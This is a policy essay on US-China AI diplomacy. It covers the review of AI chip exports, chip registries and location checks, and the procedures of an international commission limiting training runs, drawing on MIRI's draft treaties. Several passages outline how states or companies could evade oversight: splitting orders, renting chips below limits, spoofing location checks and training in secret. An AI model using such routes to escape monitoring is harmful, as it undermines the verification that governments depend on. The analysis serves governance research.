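The current talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side at the first official meeting devoted to AI in President Trump's second term, as Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed.

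AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and takes up three sentences. The two sides started a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, planned another exchange in November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version is nearly identical, but it schedules the next exchange "by" November and calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

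Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear from public accounts whether the planned exchange between officials also took place. The table shows what the two sides had said by early December and how much of it they had put in writing.

| Subject | Source of the claim | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, September | Yes, in both lists |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Yes, in both lists |
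| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November | An American expectation in a prepared speech |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi, 19 November | In China's account, as Xi's own remark |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, 20 November | None released after the talks |

The last item would be the most important if it were firm. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) relies on Bessent's description of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention it. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Either state would struggle to allege a breach, because the two sides have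 not published the same promise.

The incident channel exists on paper but still lacks rules. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn.

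The Treasury now leads the American side of the U.S.-China AI talks. In an earlier round, under President Biden, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Those agencies treated AI as a security problem to manage, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship. The Joint Commission had more continuity, with a designated chair and a duty to meet every quarter.

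The two governments could agree on a channel fairly easily because it limits neither of them and so avoids most of the difficulties a commission would face. It could still give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information, the kind of modest start Baker recommends. Limits would be harder to agree on. At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

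## Reviewing transfers of AI chips

Washington and Beijing separately review sales of AI chips to China. In 2026 a Chinese company that wanted the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, needed permission from both. A joint review modelled on the Iran deal's procurement channel would combine the two decisions and give the agreement's other members a say.

### What the United States allows

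The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses these exports, normally refused applications for chips as capable as the H200. It now considers each application on its merits, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is 15,840. The H200 has more memory but about the same TPP. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet these main conditions:

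- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- China and Macau receive no more than half as much capacity in that model as American customers have received.
- The sale does not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment.
- The chips are not for military use, and no military user will have remote access to them.
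- The exporter describes the site's security and how the buyer screens its customers, and lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

Officials can refuse an application even if it meets every condition. Faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, still face a presumption of denial. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

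The bureau says it will routinely check what exporters certify, but none of the required certifications involves a visit to the data centre after delivery. The US State Department has a fuller system for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how department officials can check a sale before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

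### One trade, two governments

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export control law to publish licensing information on Nvidia and AMD chips for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). The United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips in six months, some to companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Three people told The Information that the head of the licensing bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

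Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China licensed imports case by case, and each company had to keep most of the chips the United States let it buy, thought to be up to 100,000, outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

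A joint review could have let other governments question the American approvals, and a fixed deadline might have protected licensing staff from pressure to hurry, but neither would have made the Chinese government want the chips.

### Replacing each part of the channel

| Part | Iran deal | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Two lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Limits on chip performance, with scheduled revisions |
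| Declared use and site | The item's purpose and location | The data centre's address, owner, power supply and large customers |
| Certificate | Signed by an Iranian authority | Signed by the buyer's government, plus a laboratory report on the chips |
| Deadline | Silence counts as approval after 30 working days | The same, with one pause for a specific question |
| Check after delivery | The exporting state may visit | A joint team visits a random share of sites |

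The control list would need the most updating. The American limit of 21,000 is based on the chips of a particular period, and the bureau can change it alone. Under a consensus rule, one member could block a change to an outdated limit, so the agreement should have each limit expire on a set date unless the members renew it.

China's import licence could serve as the buyer's certificate, since Beijing already examines these orders. But a government that certifies civilian use might later want the chips for its army, so the other members would need their own evidence. Members might also distrust the laboratory that tests the chips. The American rule requires a laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no Chinese parent company, which makes sense for a national control but not for a joint one. Two laboratories, one chosen by each side, could test the same sample.

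The no-objection rule has a counterpart in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for banning superintelligent AI. Under the draft, a new international agency would review medium-sized training runs, and a run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. A deadline like this would be of little use to a chip exporter because the agency could extend it any number of times, although a government could appeal against excessive delay.

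The members would also have to decide whose purchases to review. If they reviewed only sales to China, the arrangement would be as one-sided as the Iran deal's procurement channel. An even-handed channel would also cover chips for American data centres, which cross a border too because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H200s. China would then gain a say over American purchases, and the United States would almost certainly refuse a Chinese veto. Both sides might accept advance notice of each other's large purchases, with approval required only for buyers or sites that the agreement restricts.

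The procurement channel is a better model for chip-making equipment than for AI chips. Makers sell far fewer advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, than AI chips. The machines are large, stay in one factory for years and need regular servicing, so the manufacturer's engineers often know where each one is. A commission could review each sale and require a report after each service visit.

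### A hypothetical order of 10,000 chips

Suppose the United States, China, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have set up a commission that uses the Iran deal's deadlines but omits the final stage at the Security Council. An American company wants to sell 10,000 H200 chips to a Chinese cloud provider for a named data centre near Guiyang.

The United States submits the proposal on 1 March 2027, with a Chinese certificate, and the Coordinator circulates it the next day. By the first deadline, 30 March, four states have approved and Japan has asked for more time. Japan does not reply by 13 April, so the order passes, 43 days after the proposal was submitted. If Japan had objected on 30 March, two other members could have taken the case to the full commission by 6 April. The commission would then have had until 20 April to reach consensus.

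| Question | Before shipment | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips H200s? | Yes, from a laboratory sample | Yes, by inspection |
| Can the site power them? | Probably, from satellite images and grid records | Yes |
| Who controls the buyer? | Partly, from company records and intelligence | Partly |
| Are all 10,000 there? | No | Yes, on the day of the visit |
| Who is renting them? | Only what the buyer declares | Partly, from the operator's records |
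| What are they computing? | No | Not reliably, without access to code or activity logs |

The building's power supply is a useful clue because 10,000 H200s can draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A small warehouse without a large grid connection could not run them. Even if the building is suitable, the chips may still go elsewhere.

A reviewer would also need to know what other chips the buyer owns. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 290 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If the buyer combined the chips from ten orders of this size, it could finish in a month. A commission that judged each order separately could approve all ten without noticing that the buyer could combine them into a much larger cluster.

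### How large an order to review

States submitted 37 proposals to the Iran channel in about two and a half years, or about 15 a year. The American licensing bureau expected its January 2026 rule alone to bring in 100 more applications a year. A joint review's caseload would depend mostly on the minimum order size it covered.

The table applies four possible thresholds to the 900,000 chips that the United States approved in six months. The last column gives the largest possible number of cases, assuming that every chip is an H200 and every order is exactly the threshold size.

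| Threshold | TPP | H200s | Cases in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster that must be at a declared site under the draft treaty | 253,440 | 16 | 56,250 |
| American limit on remote access, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | About 760 | About 1,190 |
| American exemption for small buyers, January 2025 | 26,900,000 | About 1,700 | About 530 |
| The hypothetical order | 158,400,000 | 10,000 | 90 |

Even 90 cases would be about seven times as many as the Iran channel received in its busiest half-year. A threshold of 16 chips may work for a register of sites, but diplomats could not review every order above it.

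The exemption for small buyers comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule the United States has since rescinded. The exemption did not apply to sales to China. Its limit covered the total a buyer received in a calendar year, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. A commission would need a similar annual limit, or a company could avoid review by splitting one large order into many small ones.

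Approving sites rather than individual shipments would reduce the caseload further. In 2024 the United States began letting trusted data centres in certain countries get advance approval to receive chips, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. The US government has cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. If each company declared three data centres and the commission approved a yearly allowance for each site, the commission would have 30 cases a year. Sellers would then only need to report each shipment.

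The members might start by requiring full review for any site that would hold more than 10,000 H200s or their equivalent, and notification for any buyer that receives more than 1,000 in a year. These numbers are guesses, and the members should revise them after a year of real cases.

### Chips that move or serve someone else

Critics can object that reviewers approve a location and a use, but the buyer can later change both. An operator can move chips to another building, switch them from running a shopping site to training a model, or rent them to a customer abroad. Iran's imported machine tools could also be moved or put to another use, but they could not be operated over the internet from another country.

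For years, American rules largely did not restrict remote use of chips. The licensing bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not legally import by renting them in another country.

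A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. The bureau wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes:

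- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- The requirement also covers a data centre that changes its use after delivery.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

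A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit everywhere. Training one large model that way would be harder, but the company could run many copies of a finished one.

Enforcement can also fail after someone raises a suspicion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records to find out whether American officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, which involves suspected diversion of Nvidia chips and an investigation in Singapore.

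A commission could follow the November rule by tying its approval of a sale to a specific site and its large customers. The operator would have to submit a new proposal before moving the chips or renting a large share of them to an undeclared customer. The commission could then review the changes that operators report. Unreported changes would be a clear breach, but the commission would still need a way to detect them.

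### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the seller and buyer would both report every transfer. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global registry, with checks on buyers and on each chip's location after sale. They acknowledge that some of their measures, especially hardware changes, are not ready to use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would give governments 120 days to find and list every cluster above the 16-chip threshold.

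A shared registry would have helped with the H200s in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already arrived, but the Chinese government had not yet let them into the mainland. The registry would have listed them as shipped but not installed, and inspectors would have known which warehouses to visit.

Entries could be false, so several proposals add a location check. In one version, a trusted server sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. That would show that a chip registered in Singapore had not gone to China.

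A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. The owner could also disconnect the chip, or try to extract its secret code and use it to answer from another device. Even a perfect location check would not reveal what the chip was computing or for whom.

The American Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips, which could be inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing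 in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's account suggests that engineers could build the checks, but it doesn't show how well they would withstand a government trying to defeat them.

In November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose only one of the permitted methods and would have up to a year to require it. The bill also calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so an operator might have time to prepare. These criticisms apply equally to a joint commission, which should choose its own inspection dates.

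China would also worry that an American-designed tracking system might collect data or switch chips off, as well as report their location. Engineers from both countries would have to examine the code, and Chinese chips would need the same checks. Until the two countries agree on a design, a registry with surprise visits is more realistic.

### Chips made in China

A channel for imports cannot cover chips that a country makes for itself. Wasil, Reed and colleagues list local manufacture among the ways to evade customs monitoring. This is already a practical problem, since Chinese chips had come to dominate China's market by August 2026, according to James.

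Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. If the restrictions continue, a channel limited to imports will cover a shrinking share of the chips in China. The members could extend the channel by having chip factories declare their output and admit inspectors, another method that Wasil and colleagues discuss. Each chip would then enter the registry at the factory, whether or not it was for export. American companies' chips would have to enter the registry the same way, or China would have no reason to agree.

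### When the seller or buyer backs out

A commission that permits a sale cannot make a company go through with it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Companies that wanted to trade with Iran had a related problem when banks refused to handle payments for approved sales.

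This matters little if the members want the channel mainly for information, because they would still learn about the orders that companies did place, and an unused channel costs little to keep open. It matters much more if chips are China's reward for accepting limits on AI. The American government could promise to decide on licence applications by a deadline and not to revoke a licence without a finding of misuse, but it could not easily promise that a private company would deliver the chips.

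The trade also gives Washington less leverage than its licensing rules suggest. The Chinese government has left some 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so a threat to cut off the supply would put little pressure on it.

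## Writing the rules of a commission for AI

There are many proposals for tracking chips but few for how an AI commission would run its meetings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them and the technical means of checking compliance, then covers only the last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the fullest drafts of the institutions. It wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

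MIRI has published two draft agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create a worldwide agency, partly modelled on the treaty that bans chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other states could join. They appear in the table as the treaty draft and the US-China draft.

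| Rule | Treaty draft | US-China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, at first |
| Chair | Elected by the council | None |
| Ordering an inspection of a suspect site | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding a breach | Majority | Consensus |
| Urgent change to a limit | Takes effect at once; lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves | Takes effect at once; lapses after 30 days unless both members approve |
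| Reply to a complaint | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | The same |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

Both drafts would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, with a few exceptions, and require advance notice of any above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. But a government that rejects the ban could still use the procedures, which would work much the same way with a higher limit.

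### Two, three or five members

Scher and colleagues start the council with two members, the United States and China, because these countries lead in AI and a small council can change the agreement quickly. But with only two members, neither can outvote the other. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the council could act as a neutral arbitrator in disputes, but it would have no neutral member if one of the two accused the other.

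A third member could break the tie, but it would then decide every dispute between the other two. Both would pressure it, and each would reject a candidate that seemed close to its rival. The Iran deal's Advisory Board also depended on a third person whom both sides accepted, and there is no record that the board ever met.

With five members, the council could include Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which make equipment or components that AI chips require. Their support would make a cut in supplies more effective. However, China would probably see all three as American partners and expect to lose most votes, as Iran did under the majority rule for inspections.

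Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement. Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under a similar agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

Washington and Beijing would probably accept no more than two voting members at first. The US-China draft lets the council invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information. Those states could then judge a complaint for themselves before deciding whether to support a penalty.

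### A chair, or none

A rotating chair treats the members equally and costs little, but the accused state might hold the chair when a complaint arrives. The treaty draft has a vice-chair who could preside in that case. An outside chair would avoid the conflict, but both governments would have to trust an outsider with their secrets.

A two-member commission can manage without a chair if no important step requires one. Under the US-China draft, a state sends its complaint directly to the state it accuses and copies the Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical staff. The Director-General could also keep the register of complaints and call a meeting whenever either member asks for one.

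That arrangement makes the Director-General's appointment important. Both governments have to agree on a candidate every four years, and the draft has no rule for what happens if they cannot. Governments can block appointments, as Russia and China did when they kept the UN's panel on Iran empty by rejecting the proposed experts. To avoid a vacancy, the drafters could let the outgoing Director-General stay for up to a year, after which two deputies, one from each side, would take turns in the post.

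### Where consensus should give way

Requiring consensus to loosen a limit is a good rule because it prevents one impatient government from weakening the agreement. But consensus is a poor rule for tightening limits, which an AI commission would have to do often because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year.

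The US-China draft allows the Director-General to lower a limit immediately in an emergency. But the change lapses after 30 days unless both members approve it, so a government that preferred the old limit could restore it by withholding approval. In a body of two, the solution is to reverse the default, so that the lower limit stays in force unless both members vote to raise it.

The same reversal would help with inspections. Under the US-China draft, either member can refuse an inspection of its own territory by withholding consent in the council. If the rule were reversed, the inspection would go ahead unless both members cancelled it. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would discourage a rival from using them to harass the other.

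The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors, which could give it a second veto. Drafters could require each government to approve a list of inspectors in advance and bar it from rejecting anyone on the list once an inspection is ordered.

### What to publish, and when

MIRI's drafts differ on who receives information. Under the treaty draft, the agency keeps declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and then it gives every member enough information to judge the case. Under the US-China draft, the technical staff pass everything they learn to both governments.

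The drafts require less disclosure to the public. A state that uses force under either draft must publicly explain its reasons as soon as security permits. But neither draft requires the council to publish its rulings on what a limit means or whether someone broke it. The Iran deal's secret rulings suggest that this omission would cause trouble.

Unlike the Iran deal's drafters, the members should make publication the default. They would need an exception for code, data and the technical details of a dangerous method, because publishing these could help others build a banned system.

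The two governments should also publish a single text in both languages. Beijing announced the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society wrote about the dialogue.

### How long a complaint should take

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. MIRI chose five days instead because digital developments happen quickly, according to the commentary on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence. The commentary adds that even five days may be too long.

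The five-day limit applies only to the accused state's reply. Neither draft sets a deadline for the council to decide what to do next, so a complaint could last for years, as the E3's did. A complete timetable needs a time limit for each later stage and a rule for what happens when the members miss one.

#### A hypothetical training run

Suppose two states have limited every training run to 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. On 1 March 2027, one accuses the other of a run that will exceed the limit. The run began on 9 February on 100,000 H200 chips, which together perform about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations a day at 40% of their rated speed. If nobody intervenes, the run will pass the limit on 10 March and finish on 8 April at twice the limit.

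The table compares the Iran deal's deadlines with a faster set. In the faster set, the five days for a reply and the 24 hours for access come from MIRI's drafts. The one day for ordering an inspection and the five days for the inspectors to report are additions.

| Date | Iran deal's clock | Faster clock | Calculations, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Complaint | Complaint | 68% |
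| 6 March | Talks continue | The accused state has to reply | 86% |
| 8 March | Talks continue | Inspectors enter the site | 92% |
| 13 March | Talks continue | Inspectors report | 109% |
| 16 March | The first stage ends | | 120% |
| 5 April | Day 35: the complaints procedure ends | | 188% |
| 8 April | The accuser may seek a penalty | | 200%, run complete |
| 5 May | Day 65: the penalty takes effect | | Complete for 27 days |

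Under the Iran deal's timetable, the accused state would have had a finished model for almost four weeks before it faced a penalty. Under the faster timetable, inspectors would arrive two days before the training run passed the limit, but their report would come three days too late to prevent the breach.

A lower limit would leave even less time. One proposal described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would ban runs above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which this cluster could perform in about a week. The cluster would pass MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in seven hours, so a complaint about a run of that size could only establish what had already happened.

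The US-China draft therefore relies on checks before a run starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing any run above 10<sup>22</sup> calculations. The draft also bans clusters larger than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

#### How fast the laboratories move

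Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace it would release two or three models during the Iran deal's 35 days and four or five during its 65. A reply within five days would usually arrive before the next release.

Releases are an imperfect guide to large training runs, however. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google had been releasing small, cheap models quickly while its flagship, promised for June, had still not appeared. The fourth Flash model scored only one point higher than the third on Artificial Analysis' main index. A commission would need a short deadline for complaints about releasing a model, but it could take a few weeks to consider a complaint about a large training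 run, provided that the run stopped in the meantime.

### What has to stop during a complaint

In the hypothetical case, a pause within 24 hours would hold the run at 72% of the limit. The members could then take the full 35 days without a breach. A pause would therefore protect the limit better than a shorter deadline, and it is the main protection that the Iran deal lacked.

MIRI's drafts only partly provide for a pause. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, but a state accused of such a run can continue it by denying the accusation. Under the US-China draft, the technical staff can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but the United States and China can each veto the order.

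An automatic pause would be expensive if the accusation were false. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, about $500,000 for 16, the idle chips in this example would be worth roughly $3 billion. A government could also accuse its rival just to slow it down.

Pausing a training run would mainly cause delay, because engineers can save a partly trained model and resume later. To limit the disruption, the pause could cover only the run named in the complaint and end after 14 days unless inspectors had confirmed the breach or been refused entry. A second pause of the same run would require new evidence.

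During the pause, the accused state should also leave the chips in place, preserve its activity logs and not copy the model to another site. The accusing state should keep to its own limits. In the Iran dispute, each side responded to the other's reduced compliance by reducing its own, which left the commission with more breaches to discuss.

### What could return automatically

An AI agreement would have no old UN sanctions to restore, so its members would need other penalties. The table lists five that could begin without a new negotiation.

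| Penalty | Whom it could affect | Punishes the breach or ends the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A cut in chip sales | Mainly China | Punishes, if the cut is limited |
| Permission for a matching training run | Either side | Punishes if it covers one run; a general release ends the agreement |
| Loss of shared data | Either side | Punishes, but makes both sides more suspicious |
| Seizure of chips held in a third country | Either side | Punishes, if the share is small |
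| Remote shutdown of chips | Either side | Probably ends the agreement |

**Chip sales.** Washington caps H200 sales to China at half of Nvidia's American sales, according to The Next Web. After a breach, it could lower the cap to a quarter for a year. This would be much milder than restoring six UN resolutions. But the penalty would work only against China, and China's reluctance to import these chips suggests that it would not suffer much. Other suppliers might also fill the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is difficult to design shared export controls that would still work if a member later decided to break the agreement.

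One possible penalty is to let the injured state conduct one training run that exceeds the limit by as much as the violator's did, with inspectors present. This is the most even-handed penalty, because each side has the same thing to lose. But it permits more of the training the agreement is meant to restrict, and it gives a government that wants to train a larger model a motive to find a breach.

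If the injured state dropped its limits altogether, the agreement would probably be over. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses agreements in which states use features built into chips to show that they are complying. According to the paper, if one state stopped complying and allowing checks, the others would probably do the same, leaving everyone in more danger.

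**Shared data.** A state in breach could lose access to the others' model test results or safety research. This penalty would be fairly mild, but quick and easy to reverse. Members should not withhold declarations about chips and training runs, since a government that can no longer see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. The US-China draft forbids the technical staff to withhold any information from either government, so it would need an exception even for withholding test results or safety research.

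Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options left out of their draft. Each side could install switches on its large clusters that let the other side shut them down permanently. Chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Or the members could place important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could seize it if a member left the agreement.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also lists shared control and remote enforcement among the features that chips might one day have. But a review of the technology, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet meet the standard governments would need.

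A permanent shutdown would also repeat snapback's main fault of applying the maximum penalty to every breach. It could disable hospitals and banks along with the offending laboratory. Expiring approvals would be better, because governments could withhold them for some chips and restore them later. Storing a small share of each side's chips abroad needs no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the country that held them.

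#### Who sets off the penalty

MIRI's council could order extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. In the US-China draft, all of these need consensus, so either country could block any of them when it was accused.

Both drafts also let any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The member should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it may go on to cyberattacks or military strikes. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, and in the US-China draft the attacker could veto a finding against itself if it sat on the council. Oddly, this means a member can attack without anyone's consent, although the council needs the accused state's consent to impose milder penalties.

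Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but note that precedents show only that governments can do something, not that it will work. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites as a result of the strikes. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China would also be hard to believe, since both countries have nuclear weapons.

An automatic penalty should depend on something inspectors can record, such as a refusal to admit them within 24 hours or a measurement above the limit, rather than on the accuser's opinion, as it did under snapback. The penalty should start small, grow if the breach continues, and end when inspectors confirm that the breach has stopped.

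### Ending the agreement and leaving it

MIRI's draft agreements have no end date, and their members would hold a review conference every three years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

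Nobody yet knows what those conditions should be, and an advantage of Finke's approach is that it allows for this. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty can end. But laboratories could prepare for a fixed end date, as Finke acknowledges, and any member could end the agreement by refusing an extension. Given the E3's experience with a deadline in 2025, a safer rule would be to renew the agreement every two years unless a member gave notice.

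Existing treaties require very different amounts of notice:

| Treaty | Notice |
|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| New START | 3 months |
| START I | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years |

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. This is meant to let members respond if a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and begins building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it was finished. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

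MIRI worries more about the state that leaves. The 12 months MIRI proposes are meant to give inspectors time to make sure the state cannot build a dangerous system afterwards. The state would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A great power that left to build more advanced AI would almost certainly refuse.

For an agreement between the United States and China, the longer notice makes more sense. Scher and colleagues think the next country is probably a couple of years behind, so a departing member is a more immediate danger than an outsider. The drafters could still allow a four-month exit if the technical staff confirmed that an outsider was building a cluster large enough to exceed the limit.

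The rules should also cover complaints that are still open when a member withdraws. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a departing state bound while it is involved in an armed conflict. An AI agreement could likewise keep a departing member bound until any complaint against it was closed, but for perhaps six extra months at most, so that its accuser could not delay its exit indefinitely.

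### Can any procedure hold a great power?

A sceptic may still doubt that these improvements would matter, because the rules on compliance or withdrawal in past agreements did not stop governments that had decided to leave. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the Iran deal in 2018 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its nuclear programme.

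AI could make the temptation stronger. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a 12-month rule, the leading state would have to announce its departure and then hold back for longer than its lead. It might prefer to leave without notice, or to train in secret first.

Finke largely accepts the sceptics' premise. Without hardware that lets states stop one another's AI development, great powers would suffer little material harm from breaking the agreement. Their main reason to comply would be their reputation, which matters more if they still expect to gain from trade. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

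Some researchers hope that AI itself could make promises more reliable. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that carry out instructions but refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty. An official who wanted to break the treaty quietly would then get no help from the government's own AI systems. But the proposal depends on solving open technical and legal problems, and a government that openly wanted to leave the treaty could switch to agents without the restriction.

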